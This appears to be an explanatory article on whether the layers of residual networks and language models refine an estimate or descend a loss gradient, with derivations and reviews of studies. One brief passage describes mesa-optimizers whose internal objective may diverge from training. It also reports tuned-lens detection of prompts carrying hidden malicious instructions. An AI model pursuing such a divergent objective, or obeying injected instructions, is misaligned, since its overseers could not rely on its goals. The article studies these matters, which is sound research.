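# Gradient descent in activation space and iterative inference: what the layers of a deep network do, and the evidence

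## What it means for a network to descend a gradient in its activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into a prediction by passing it through a stack of layers. Engineers train the network by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights in small steps that reduce the error of its predictions. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations, which are the numbers the layers compute from an input, change with each input. Gradient descent in activation space is the hypothesis that each layer of a trained network shifts the activations in a direction that lowers some error, much as training adjusts the weights. Iterative inference is the broader hypothesis that successive layers keep improving one estimate, by whatever method. Researchers proposed both ideas for image classifiers in 2016 and 2017 and have since applied them to language models.

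### Layers that add

The hidden state is the list of activations that a network holds after a given layer. A language model holds one such list for every token, a token being a word or part of a word. In older designs each layer computes a new hidden state and discards the old one. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, let the layers add to the hidden state instead. With $h_l$ for the hidden state after layer $l$, the rule is

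$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F(h_l)$$

This is a residual connection. The added vector $F(h_l)$ is the block update, where a block is one layer or a small group of layers that share a connection.

Kaiming He and colleagues wanted to fix a training problem. Without residual connections, their 34-layer image classifier made more mistakes than their 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). It also did worse on its training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. In principle the deeper network could copy the shallower one and have its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution. A residual connection makes it easy for a layer to leave its input unchanged, because $F$ only has to output zero. With these connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

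Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, kept the design. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that works on each token separately. Both take the hidden state as input and add their output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream. The final hidden state is the token's starting vector plus all the block updates. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents that sum under the heading of iterative refinement. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the sum runs over 96 layers and each hidden state has 12,288 numbers.

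Each layer adds its update to the existing state, and whatever the update does not cancel remains, so refinement is a natural reading of what layers do. Refinement is not inevitable, because a block's update can be large enough to swamp the old state, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase information by adding its negative.

### Two gradients of the same loss

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each number in a chosen set increases, so it depends on whether that set is the network's weights or its activations.

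A network might have the hidden state $h = (1, 2)$ and a final classifier that chooses between "cat" and "dog" by the score $s = 2h_1 - h_2$. The probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score here is 0, so the probability is one half, and if the input is a photograph of a cat, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The activation gradient is the derivative of this loss with respect to the hidden state, with the weights 2 and −1 held fixed. In this example, it equals $(-1, 0.5)$. A gradient descent step with step size 0.2 adds $(0.2, -0.1)$ to the hidden state, which becomes $(1.2, 1.9)$. This raises the score to 0.5 and lowers the loss to 0.474.

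Training starts from the same loss but differentiates with respect to the weights, which gives $(-0.5, -1)$. A step of the same size changes the weights to 2.1 and −0.8 and leaves the hidden state at $(1, 2)$. The score is again 0.5 and the loss again 0.474, so the two steps reduce the loss equally for this photograph, though the exact match is a coincidence of the numbers. The new weights will also affect every later photograph, whereas the new hidden state is discarded once the network has answered. Training changes hidden states too, but indirectly. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a paper on defensive training methods for language models, distinguishes the activation gradient at one layer and token from the change that fine-tuning actually produces there, which comes about through the weights and depends on the losses at many tokens.

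The gradient in the cat example depends on the correct label. If the photograph had shown a dog, the activation gradient would have been $(1, -0.5)$, exactly the reverse. At inference, the network has no label, so it cannot compute this gradient. At most, its blocks can use evidence from the input to produce updates that tend to point in a direction that lowers the loss. The claim that blocks descend the output loss is therefore about the direction of their updates, and it does not require the network to calculate a gradient.

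Researchers usually measure that direction by gradient alignment, the cosine between the block update and the activation gradient. It ranges from −1, when the update points straight downhill, to +1, when it points straight uphill. The update $(0.2, -0.1)$ has an alignment of −1. The update $(0.2, 0.3)$ is almost sideways, with an alignment of −0.12, but it also lowers the loss, to 0.644. A negative value therefore shows that a small update lowers the loss, but not that the update is a gradient step.

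The activation gradient at an early layer of a deep network is the gradient of the final loss, so it depends on what the later blocks do. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) writes it as the gradient at the last layer carried back through every remaining block. One could instead apply the final classifier directly to the early hidden state and differentiate the resulting early-exit loss. The two gradients can point in very different directions. Suppose one block remains in the cat example and its update swaps the two numbers. Then the final loss falls if the second number rises, while the early-exit loss falls if the first does, and the cosine between the two gradients is −0.8.

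### Three accounts of what the layers do

On the loss-descent account, each block moves the hidden state down the gradient of the network's output loss. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) proposed this account for image classifiers, using a first-order approximation of the loss to argue that training pushes block updates in this direction. The paper's wording covers both a weaker claim, that updates point at least partly downhill, which would require a negative gradient alignment, and a stronger claim, that each block approximates a gradient step, which would require an alignment close to −1.

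The implicit-learner account concerns a different error, and it grew out of a puzzle about language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 often did better at a task when the prompt contained solved examples, even though its weights never changed. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. This behaviour is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The behaviour does not presuppose gradient descent either. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explained it as the model inferring a hidden concept that the examples share.

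Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, offered the gradient-based explanation. They hypothesised that the forward pass, the single run from input to prediction, contains a second and much smaller model, and that the layers train it on the prompt. In the simplest case it is linear, $y = Wx$, and the layers reduce its squared error on the $N$ examples:

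$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

The matrix $W$ is not one of the transformer's weights. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), which extends the idea to next-token prediction, describes such parameters as part of the model's short-term memory and specific to one sequence.

Suppose a prompt gives the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and then asks about 3. The small model has one parameter, $w$, which starts at 0. With a step size of 0.2, successive gradient steps take $w$ to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the prediction for 3 moves to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. If each layer performs one step, a deeper network gets closer to 6. Now suppose the text continues with 7. Descending the output loss would move the prediction toward 7, while the small model still approaches 6 because it is fitted only to the two pairs.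 The small model's error and the output loss usually fall together, which makes the two accounts hard to separate, since a network could lower its output loss by running a small learner.

Iterative inference asks for less than either. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, suggested that the first block in a group makes a rough estimate of some features and that the following blocks sharpen it without changing what each number stands for. If $A_i$ is the value on which feature $i$ finally settles and $a_i^k$ is its value after block $k$, they require that

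$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

on average over inputs. Early estimates may be noisy, but they should not be off in a consistent direction. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. In three of its four groups of blocks the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The test involves no loss and no derivative.

Gradient descent that takes several steps is thus one kind of iterative inference. The estimate it improves is the hidden state on the loss-descent account and the small model on the implicit-learner account. But not all iterative inference is gradient descent. A sorting program that repeatedly passes through a list, swapping neighbours that are out of order, improves one estimate in one format without following a gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues obscured this difference by defining iterative inference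 as movement down the loss surface. The wider definition is worth keeping because any small update that lowers the loss has negative gradient alignment, whatever procedure produced it, so negative alignment is weak evidence for gradient descent in particular.

### Composition and averaging

One of the two alternatives to both kinds of account is composition, the textbook picture of deep learning, in which each layer does a different job with the results of the one before: edges, then simple shapes, then whole objects. The intermediate states are then parts of a calculation, not drafts of the answer. Predictions read from later layers would still be better than those from earlier ones, because it is easier to classify an image from features such as faces than from edges. This point came up in the discussion of the 2023 forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*.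 A network can also combine composition and refinement. In Greff and colleagues' account, the blocks within each group refine a representation, and the representation changes between groups.

The other rival explanation is averaging. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, noted that an input can pass through each block or skip it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ routes from input to output. They argued that the network behaves like an ensemble of shallower networks that do not depend strongly on one another. On this view, each layer contributes a noisy version of the same correction, and depth helps because the noise partly cancels.

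Averaging is easy to mistake for refinement, and the test of Greff and colleagues does not separate them: an average over more and more noisy guesses is also right on average and also grows steadier. The difference lies in whether a layer responds to the error that remains. If five people guess the weight of an ox without conferring, the average of their guesses improves with each person. If each one sees the current guess and corrects it, that is refinement. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, built a case of pure averaging. Their simplified transformers had to find the two items in the context most similar to a query and average their labels. Every layer worked from the same unchanging context, so the output was exactly the mean of $L$ separate predictions, with the loss

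$$\mathcal{R}_L = C_L + \frac{A_L - C_L}{L}$$

Here $C_L$ is the error that the layers share, which averaging cannot remove, and $A_L - C_L$ reflects the differences between their errors. Both quantities levelled off as the models grew deeper, so the part of the loss that averaging can reduce shrank roughly as one over the depth.

Real language models may be closer to averaging than to refinement. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) compared composition, averaging and gradual movement along a smooth path. In Pythia-410m, a small open language model, 99.6% of tokens received updates of similar size throughout the middle layers. Under composition, easy tokens should finish early, but almost none did. Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, whereas on a smooth path they would point in nearly the same direction. From about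 200 data points on the Chinchilla family of models, they estimated that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with inverse proportionality to depth. From these results and small networks trained for comparison, they concluded that averaging best describes most layers, though the first and last layers behave differently.

That result is evidence against the idea that layers take many small gradient steps on a smooth loss, because successive steps would then point in similar directions. It is weaker evidence against iterative inference in general, because neighbouring updates would also look unrelated if each layer corrected a different part of the estimate.

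### Why the answer matters

The choice between these accounts affects how people assess the safety of AI systems and how far they can inspect them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A network that training has turned into an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer. Nobody writes down its objective, which may agree with the training objective on familiar inputs and diverge from it elsewhere. A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching. Likewise, a network whose blocks make updates that merely tend to lower the loss need not be a mesa-optimizer. A transformer that fits a small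 model to its prompt by gradient descent would be a simple one, and von Oswald and colleagues use the term for theirs. If iterative inference keeps the estimate in a roughly constant format, an observer can apply a lens, a map from an intermediate hidden state to a prediction over output tokens, and read the model's provisional prediction before the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) used the sequence of these predictions to detect prompts containing hidden malicious instructions, often with near-perfect accuracy.

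## Image classifiers with residual connections, 2017

The first evidence that layers refine an estimate came from removing parts of trained image classifiers. In 2016, Veit and colleagues took a network with 54 residual blocks, trained to sort CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into ten classes. They deleted one block at a time, so that the hidden state passed that point unchanged. Deleting a block usually made no noticeable difference to accuracy, though deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution lowered it modestly. In VGG, an older design without residual connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

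These results count against pure composition. If every block built new features out of the previous block's features, each deletion would give the next block input it could not use. Veit and colleagues read the results as support for averaging, because an average still works without one member and gets worse gradually as more are removed. Their network also got worse gradually, misclassifying about a fifth of the images with ten blocks deleted and failing badly with twenty deleted. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped pairs of blocks. They then retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch of images. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% after ordinary training, so training does not seem to need the longest chains of blocks. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, found the experiments meaningful but thought the interpretation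 did not justify the paper's title, which compares the networks to ensembles.

Greff and colleagues objected that the ensemble view doesn't explain how a block can keep working when its input changes. In their account, the blocks of a group refine the same features, so deleting a block gives the next one a slightly worse estimate in the format it usually receives, and swapping two blocks changes only the order of the corrections. To illustrate this, they reproduced pictures of what one filter responds to in a 50-layer network. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated the filter most strongly were three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights, which suggests that the filter had become more selective for roughly the same feature.

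Their numerical test, which found average errors near zero and a shrinking spread, is weaker evidence than the pictures. They showed that the average error is zero whenever each block's update averages zero over the inputs, and they noted that batch normalization, a common step that centres activations on zero, makes this likely anyway. The shrinking spread is also easy to obtain. If the settled value of a feature is the group's last output, the error after a given block is minus the sum of the remaining updates. That sum usually shrinks as fewer updates remain, so a random walk would also pass the test.

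### The Taylor expansion

Neither of these studies linked the blocks' updates to the loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues did so in 2017, with a short derivation. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the early-exit loss at the hidden state $h$, which at the last layer is the network's actual loss. Since block $l$ adds $F_l(h_l)$ to the hidden state,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{l+1}) = \mathcal{L}(h_l + F_l(h_l))$$

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there, plus its slope times the distance moved, plus corrections that grow with the square of that distance. Here it gives

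$$\mathcal{L}(h_{l+1}) = \mathcal{L}(h_l) + F_l(h_l)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l) + O(\lVert F_l(h_l)\rVert^2)$$

The middle term is the dot product of the block update with the gradient of the early-exit loss. For the last block, the left side is the final loss and the right side contains $\mathcal{L}(h_{L-1})$, the early-exit loss one block earlier. The same expansion applies to that term, then to the next one, and so on down to some layer $i$:

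$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{l=i}^{L-1} F_l(h_l)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{l=i}^{L-1} O(\lVert F_l(h_l)\rVert^2)$$

The final loss is the early-exit loss at layer $i$, plus one dot product for each remaining block, plus the squared corrections. (The published formula mistakenly starts the first sum at block 1.) Training lowers the final loss, and Jastrzębski and colleagues inferred that it therefore pushes each dot product to become negative.

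The inference needs small updates. Write $c$ for the gradient alignment, $g$ for the gradient and $\lambda$ for the greatest curvature of the loss near the hidden state. To second order, one block changes the loss by at most

$$c\,\lVert F\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\lVert F\rVert^2$$

With $c$ negative, the first term outweighs the second only if $\lVert F\rVert < 2|c|\,\lVert g\rVert/\lambda$. The guarantee therefore allows an update with an alignment of −0.1 to be only a tenth as long as one that exactly follows the negative gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues defended the approximation by showing that late updates are small compared with the hidden state. This is some support, but whether an update is small enough depends on the curvature of the loss, which the length of the hidden state does not determine.

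Training can also lower the total without making each dot product negative. It acts on the whole right side at once, so it could lower the early-exit loss at layer $i$, or rely on a few updates too large for the expansion to be useful. Nothing directly makes it spread the reduction in loss evenly over the blocks, so whether it does has to be measured.

### Measurements on four networks

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10. The first, ResNet-110, has 54 blocks in three groups of 18, with an extra layer between groups that changes the shape of the hidden state. The second is a wide network with 12 blocks, also in three groups. The team designed the other two for the study. One has 10 blocks and a hidden state of constant shape, and the other has 30 blocks and only averages neighbouring positions between groups.

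The average gradient alignment was negative in every block of all four networks, on both training and validation images. It was more negative in later blocks, especially in the two deepest networks, and was about −0.1 in the last block of ResNet-110. Researchers have since taken the same measurement in language models.

Early and late blocks differed in other ways too. In the two purpose-built networks, the first few blocks changed the hidden state drastically, with updates up to twice as long as the state itself, while later updates were much smaller. Deleting the first block ruined these networks' performance, but deleting most of the later ones had little effect. ResNet-110 and the wide network showed the same pattern more mildly. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks build new features and later blocks refine them, and that in networks with layers between groups of blocks,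 those layers build the new features instead. Their evidence for loss descent mainly concerns the later blocks.

These results involve two different gradients. The expansion uses the gradient of the early-exit loss, but in ResNet-110 the final classifier can be applied only to hidden states in the last group. In the first two groups, the measured gradient must therefore be the gradient of the final loss, backpropagated through all the remaining blocks, and the expansion does not apply to it. For the last group, Jastrzębski and colleagues also attached the classifier after individual blocks during training, and the alignment was negative there too.

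A later theorem helps to interpret the carried-back gradient. In *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that inserting a sufficiently weak new block into a trained network lowers the expected loss if the block's update has a negative dot product with the activation gradient, on average over the data. The new block could be a scaled-down copy of an existing block, placed just before the original, so negative alignment in an early group suggests that adding such a copy would slightly improve the network. This can be true even after training has finished because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, training removes the improvements available from changing the existing weights, but a new block can add directions that those weights did not offer.

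### How much a negative alignment shows

A negative dot product with the gradient only narrows the update to half of the possible directions. At a cosine similarity of −0.1, the update is 84 degrees from the downhill direction, or nearly perpendicular to it. Only 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the measurement does not show what the other 99% does. The dot products for random updates would average close to zero over thousands of images, so the effect is real, but the updates are far from gradient descent.

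Jastrzębski and colleagues nevertheless described the blocks as "implementing a gradient descent in the activation space". They also went beyond their evidence in an appendix, where they calculated that a gradient step on the first layer's weights moves that layer's output exactly along the negative gradient. They concluded that moving the output in any downhill direction has the same effect as such a step, but the calculation supports this only for movement along the negative gradient.

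A further problem follows from the expansion itself and does not come from a published critique. Suppose the early-exit loss falls from 0.50 to 0.26 over the last eight blocks, in steps small enough that the squared corrections are negligible. Then the eight dot products must add up to about −0.24, an average of −0.03 each, however the blocks arrived at their updates. Blocks that each add independent, noisy evidence for the right class would satisfy the equation, and so would blocks that compose new features, provided the classifier can make better use of each new set. Jastrzębski and colleagues separately found that accuracy rose very gradually from block to block in the last group. If the loss fell in the same gradual way, negative alignment there was almost guaranteed.

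The measurement still adds information because the expansion fixes only the sum. A few very helpful blocks could have offset others that pointed uphill on average, but no block did. The size of the cosine also matters. In the last block of ResNet-110 it is −0.1, far from the value near −1 that the stronger version of the loss-descent account requires. In the first two groups, no early-exit loss exists, so a fall in that loss cannot explain the negative values there.

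The average cosine is a poor guide to the loss because it counts every image equally. For example, a block might only make the network more confident in whichever class is already ahead. In a classifier that is right 94% of the time, this block moves most images in a direction that lowers their loss, so its average cosine is negative even though it adds no new evidence about any of them. It moves the other 6% in a direction that raises their loss, and because confident mistakes add a lot to the loss, the average loss can rise.

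Something like this may have happened in ResNet-110. Its predictions grew more confident over the last five blocks, and the test loss rose after the final block while the training loss kept falling. But growing confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because blocks also corrected mistakes. Jastrzębski and colleagues separately examined borderline images, those for which a change of less than 10% in probability would make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The next block corrected a good share of the borderline mistakes, though it lost some accuracy on images that the network had already classified correctly.

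### Comparison with gradient boosting

Gradient boosting, an older statistical method, also builds a prediction from many small corrections, and it follows a gradient by design. In each round, it computes the gradient of the loss on each training example with respect to the current prediction. It then fits a small model, often a decision tree, to the negative of that gradient and adds the model's output to the prediction. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw their aligned blocks as a link between boosting and iterative inference.

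Boosting adds up predictions, while a residual network adds up features that only the final classifier turns into a prediction. To relate the two, Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, gave each hidden state its own temporary classifier. They trained the blocks one after another and treated the change from one temporary classifier's output to the next as the correction. If each block improves on its predecessor by a minimum margin, the training error falls exponentially with depth. Ordinary training optimizes all blocks together and imposes no such condition on any of them, so the theorem shows how one could build a network that boosts, but not that existing networks do so.

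Nitanda and Suzuki (2018), in *Functional Gradient Boosting based on Residual Network Perception*, applied the gradient directly to the features. If a loss $r$ depends only on the features $\phi$, one step of gradient descent replaces $\phi$ with $\phi - \eta\nabla r(\phi)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This is a residual block whose update is $-\eta\nabla r(\phi)$. But a classification loss also depends on the label. On a finite training set, the gradient of that loss is defined by the labelled examples and is zero everywhere else, so Nitanda and Suzuki had to smooth it to update the features of a new image. A block in an ordinary classifier also receives no label, so its alignment on new images is limited by how accurately it has learned to estimate the gradient.

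### Repeating and sharing blocks

Gradient descent applies the same rule repeatedly, so reusing a block is a more demanding test than measuring the direction of its output. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained ResNet-110 for 20 extra steps, and the activations exploded. When they scaled down the block's output, the alignment stayed negative at every step and the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001. Accuracy on borderline test images, of which there were about 51 on average, rose from 43% to 53%. This is roughly five more correct answers in a test set of 10,000, and the test loss got worse. The scaling also makes the result less impressive, because small updates keep the hidden state close to where the block normally operates, which gives the alignment little chance to change.

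They also tried training with reused blocks. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) had pointed out that a residual network whose blocks share weights is a recurrent network, which applies one operation repeatedly, and reported that such a network kept most of its performance on CIFAR-10. Jastrzębski and colleagues could not reproduce this result in a deep network. In each group of ResNet-110, they made all blocks from the fifth onward share weights. Repeating the same operation made activations and gradients explode at the start of training, and the trained network did worse on validation images than ResNet-38, a much shallower network with about as many weights.

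A partial fix was to give each repetition its own batch normalization, starting with a small scale. The repetitions still shared weights, but each could rescale the activations differently.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, separate blocks | about 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| ResNet-110, shared blocks with the fix | about 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
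| ResNet-182, shared blocks with the fix | about 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| ResNet-110, separate blocks | about 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the repaired network beat ResNet-38 but not the ordinary ResNet-110. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, it did slightly worse than ResNet-38. More repetitions did not consistently improve accuracy. If the later blocks all performed the same gradient step, sharing their weights should have barely reduced accuracy. Separate weights raised accuracy by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by more than two on CIFAR-100, though part of that gap could come from the difficulty of training shared blocks.

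Later work weakened the case for a repeated procedure. Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, trained six copies of a 101-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. As in the earlier studies, predictions improved smoothly over the blocks and the networks tolerated the deletion of almost any block. But when the last block of a group was applied up to 16 more times without being scaled down, the error rose. The networks appeared to approach the answer at a steady pace, pass it and keep going, whereas a method that converges on an answer should stay near it when run for longer. Training networks under a constraint that made the blocks converge raised the error in nearly every case, and encouraging the blocks to share weights raised it too. Overshooting therefore seems to contribute to ordinary networks'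 accuracy, and is not just a side effect of training them for a fixed number of steps.

*Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) reports a pattern that fits this picture. In residual networks that classified well, the successive hidden states for a training image were equally spaced along a straight line. The pattern vanished when Li and Papyan removed the residual connections. They described such a network as moving the images of each class in a fixed direction at constant speed. Gradient descent with a fixed step size on the usual classification loss would slow down, because the gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident in the right answer. Equal spacing would be expected if each block added roughly the same push towards the class. Li and Papyan strengthened the pattern with an unusually heavy penalty on large weights, and their convolutional networks, the type closest to ResNet-110,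 classified only 87% to 89% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The lines may therefore be less straight in networks trained for the best accuracy.

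## The same measurement in language models

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment of Jastrzębski and colleagues on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. The Taylor expansion argument applies to any network with residual connections, so they expected the updates in a transformer to point in a direction that lowers the loss too. In a language model, the label is the actual next token.

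Pythia was run on about 16 million tokens of text held out of its training data. In every layer, the gradient alignment was negative at least 95% of the time. It was also small: its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, half the value in the last block of ResNet-110. At −0.05, an update is 87 degrees away from the downhill direction.

The 95% refers to whole passages, because Belrose and colleagues joined the updates for all 2,048 tokens of a passage into one vector and did the same with the gradients. Single tokens may be much less consistent. If all the vectors are equally long, the cosine for a passage is the average of the cosines for its tokens. Suppose the token cosines average −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 42% of tokens have a positive cosine. But the average over 2,048 independent tokens has a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so practically every passage has a negative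 cosine.

Joining the tokens has an advantage over the 2017 method, which counted every image equally. It gives more weight to tokens with large gradients, which are mostly those the model predicts badly. The sign of the result therefore shows whether a small step along the update would lower the total loss on the passage.

### Descending a loss without its label

Pythia's updates can point down the gradient of a loss that depends on the next token, even though Pythia has no access to that token when it computes them. The form of the gradient explains how. The last step of a language model turns the hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities $p$. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For one token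 it is $p - y$, where $y$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others.

The same context can precede different tokens. Let $q$ be the true probabilities of the next token given the context. Averaged over the tokens that could follow, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[p - y] = p - q$$

The best average step therefore moves the prediction $p$ toward $q$. To take that step, a block needs an estimate of $q$, which it can compute from the context alone.

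The argument also applies to the hidden state. Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient there in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*. They multiply $p - y$ by the transpose of the output matrix, which holds one vector per token, and then apply the derivative of the final normalization, which rescales the hidden state to a standard length. Ignoring the normalization, a gradient descent step adds the correct token's vector and subtracts the average of all the token vectors weighted by $p$. Averaging over possible labels replaces the correct token's vector with the average of all the token vectors weighted by $q$.

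Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a current prediction $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and true probabilities $q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. The ideal average step points along $q - p = (0.2, -0.1, -0.1)$. The downhill direction for the label that actually occurs is $y - p$, which differs from case to case:

| Next token | Probability | Downhill direction | Cosine with the ideal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | 0.99 |
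| Second | 0.2 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | −0.69 |
| Third | 0.1 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | −0.62 |

The average cosine is about 0.49, which corresponds to a gradient alignment of −0.49. This step lowers the average loss more than any other small step of the same length, but it raises the loss for 30% of the labels. A perfect gradient step on the average loss can therefore look mediocre when compared with the gradients for single labels.

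In this setting, descending the loss and refining the prediction are the same thing, because the average downhill direction leads from the current prediction to a better one. Large steps make the two no easier to separate. The loss is a convex function of the logits, which means that its graph never falls below its tangents. For logits $z$ and any change $\Delta$,

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)\cdot\Delta \le \mathcal{L}(z+\Delta) - \mathcal{L}(z)$$

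If a change lowers the loss, the right side is negative, so the dot product with the gradient must also be negative, however large the change is. A block that retrieves a fact and writes the answer in one jump would therefore pass this test, as would a block that takes a small gradient step. In a real transformer, the inequality is only approximate for hidden states because the final normalization breaks the convexity. Even so, negative alignment with the gradient of the early-exit loss shows little more than that this loss is falling.

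### How much of the small cosine is label noise

The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for the cosine that Belrose and colleagues could have found. The calculation is not theirs, and it concerns logits, not hidden states. If one joins many tokens like the one in the example into a long vector, the cosine between the ideal steps and the downhill directions approaches

$$\frac{\lVert q-p\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert q-p\rVert^2 + 1 - \sum_i q_i^2}}$$

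The term $1 - \sum_i q_i^2$ is the noise from the labels. It is zero if the context determines the next token, and it grows as more continuations become plausible. The ceiling is 0.34 in the example, and it falls as the prediction improves, because the correction shrinks while the noise stays the same. With $p = (0.69, 0.205, 0.105)$, where the first token's probability is one percentage point from the truth, the ceiling is 0.018. So in late layers, where the prediction is good, label noise alone could produce cosines as small as Pythia's.

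This explanation works less well for early layers. If an early layer's prediction gives the three tokens equal probability, the ceiling is 0.56, about ten times the largest magnitude in Pythia. Early updates probably consist mostly of changes that don't immediately improve the prediction, such as features that later layers will use.

Part of an update may also have no effect on the early-exit loss. Because of the final normalization, lengthening or shortening the hidden state doesn't change the prediction, but it adds to the length of the update and so reduces the cosine. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently? (2025)* found that after the first layer, most layers in the first half of the network produce updates that point partly against the hidden state they are added to. That part of the update shortens the hidden state without changing the early-exit loss.

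### What chance would produce

To show that cosines below 0.05 are not due to chance, Belrose and colleagues drew 250 random Gaussian vectors and computed the cosine for each pair. Each vector had 8,388,608 numbers, enough for 2,048 tokens with hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. Only 5% of the random cosines were below −0.0006, compared with virtually all of the real ones.

This baseline is too easy to beat. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random Gaussian vectors has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is tiny here. Such vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, but real updates and gradients favour some directions. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models (2026)* found that updates lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. In Pythia 12B, a larger model from the same family, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduces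 two outlier dimensions that dominate the variation in the hidden states.

If updates and gradients vary over the same $k$ directions, the standard deviation of a chance cosine is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. With $k = 1{,}000$, 5% of chance cosines would be below −0.052, which is more negative than any cosine in Pythia. A vector that covers 2,048 tokens probably varies over more than 1,000 directions. But even with 13 directions per token, or about 27,000 in total, 5% of chance cosines would be below −0.01, a threshold about seventeen times further from zero than under the Gaussian baseline. Pythia's cosines are therefore less remarkable in size than they appear against that baseline.

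Their sign is harder to attribute to chance. If updates and gradients varied independently around zero, the cosine would be positive about half the time, whatever the number of directions. But neither has to vary around zero. For an update $F$ and a gradient $g$, the average dot product has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[F\cdot g] = \mathbb{E}[F]\cdot\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}\big[(F-\mathbb{E}[F])\cdot(g-\mathbb{E}[g])\big]$$

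A block could make the first part negative by adding the same vector to every token, regardless of the text. When Belrose and colleagues applied the final classifier to intermediate hidden states of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the predictions consistently favoured some tokens over others. In most layers, the average prediction differed from the model's final average prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. Adding a fixed vector that shifts predictions away from the favoured tokens would therefore lower the early-exit loss on almost any passage.

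Activation gradients have a shared direction. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* averaged them over two separate samples of data and tested whether the averages pointed the same way. In Pythia and similar models, the averages disagreed less often as the models got wider. These were gradients of the final loss, so the concern also applies to the final loss, not just the early-exit loss.

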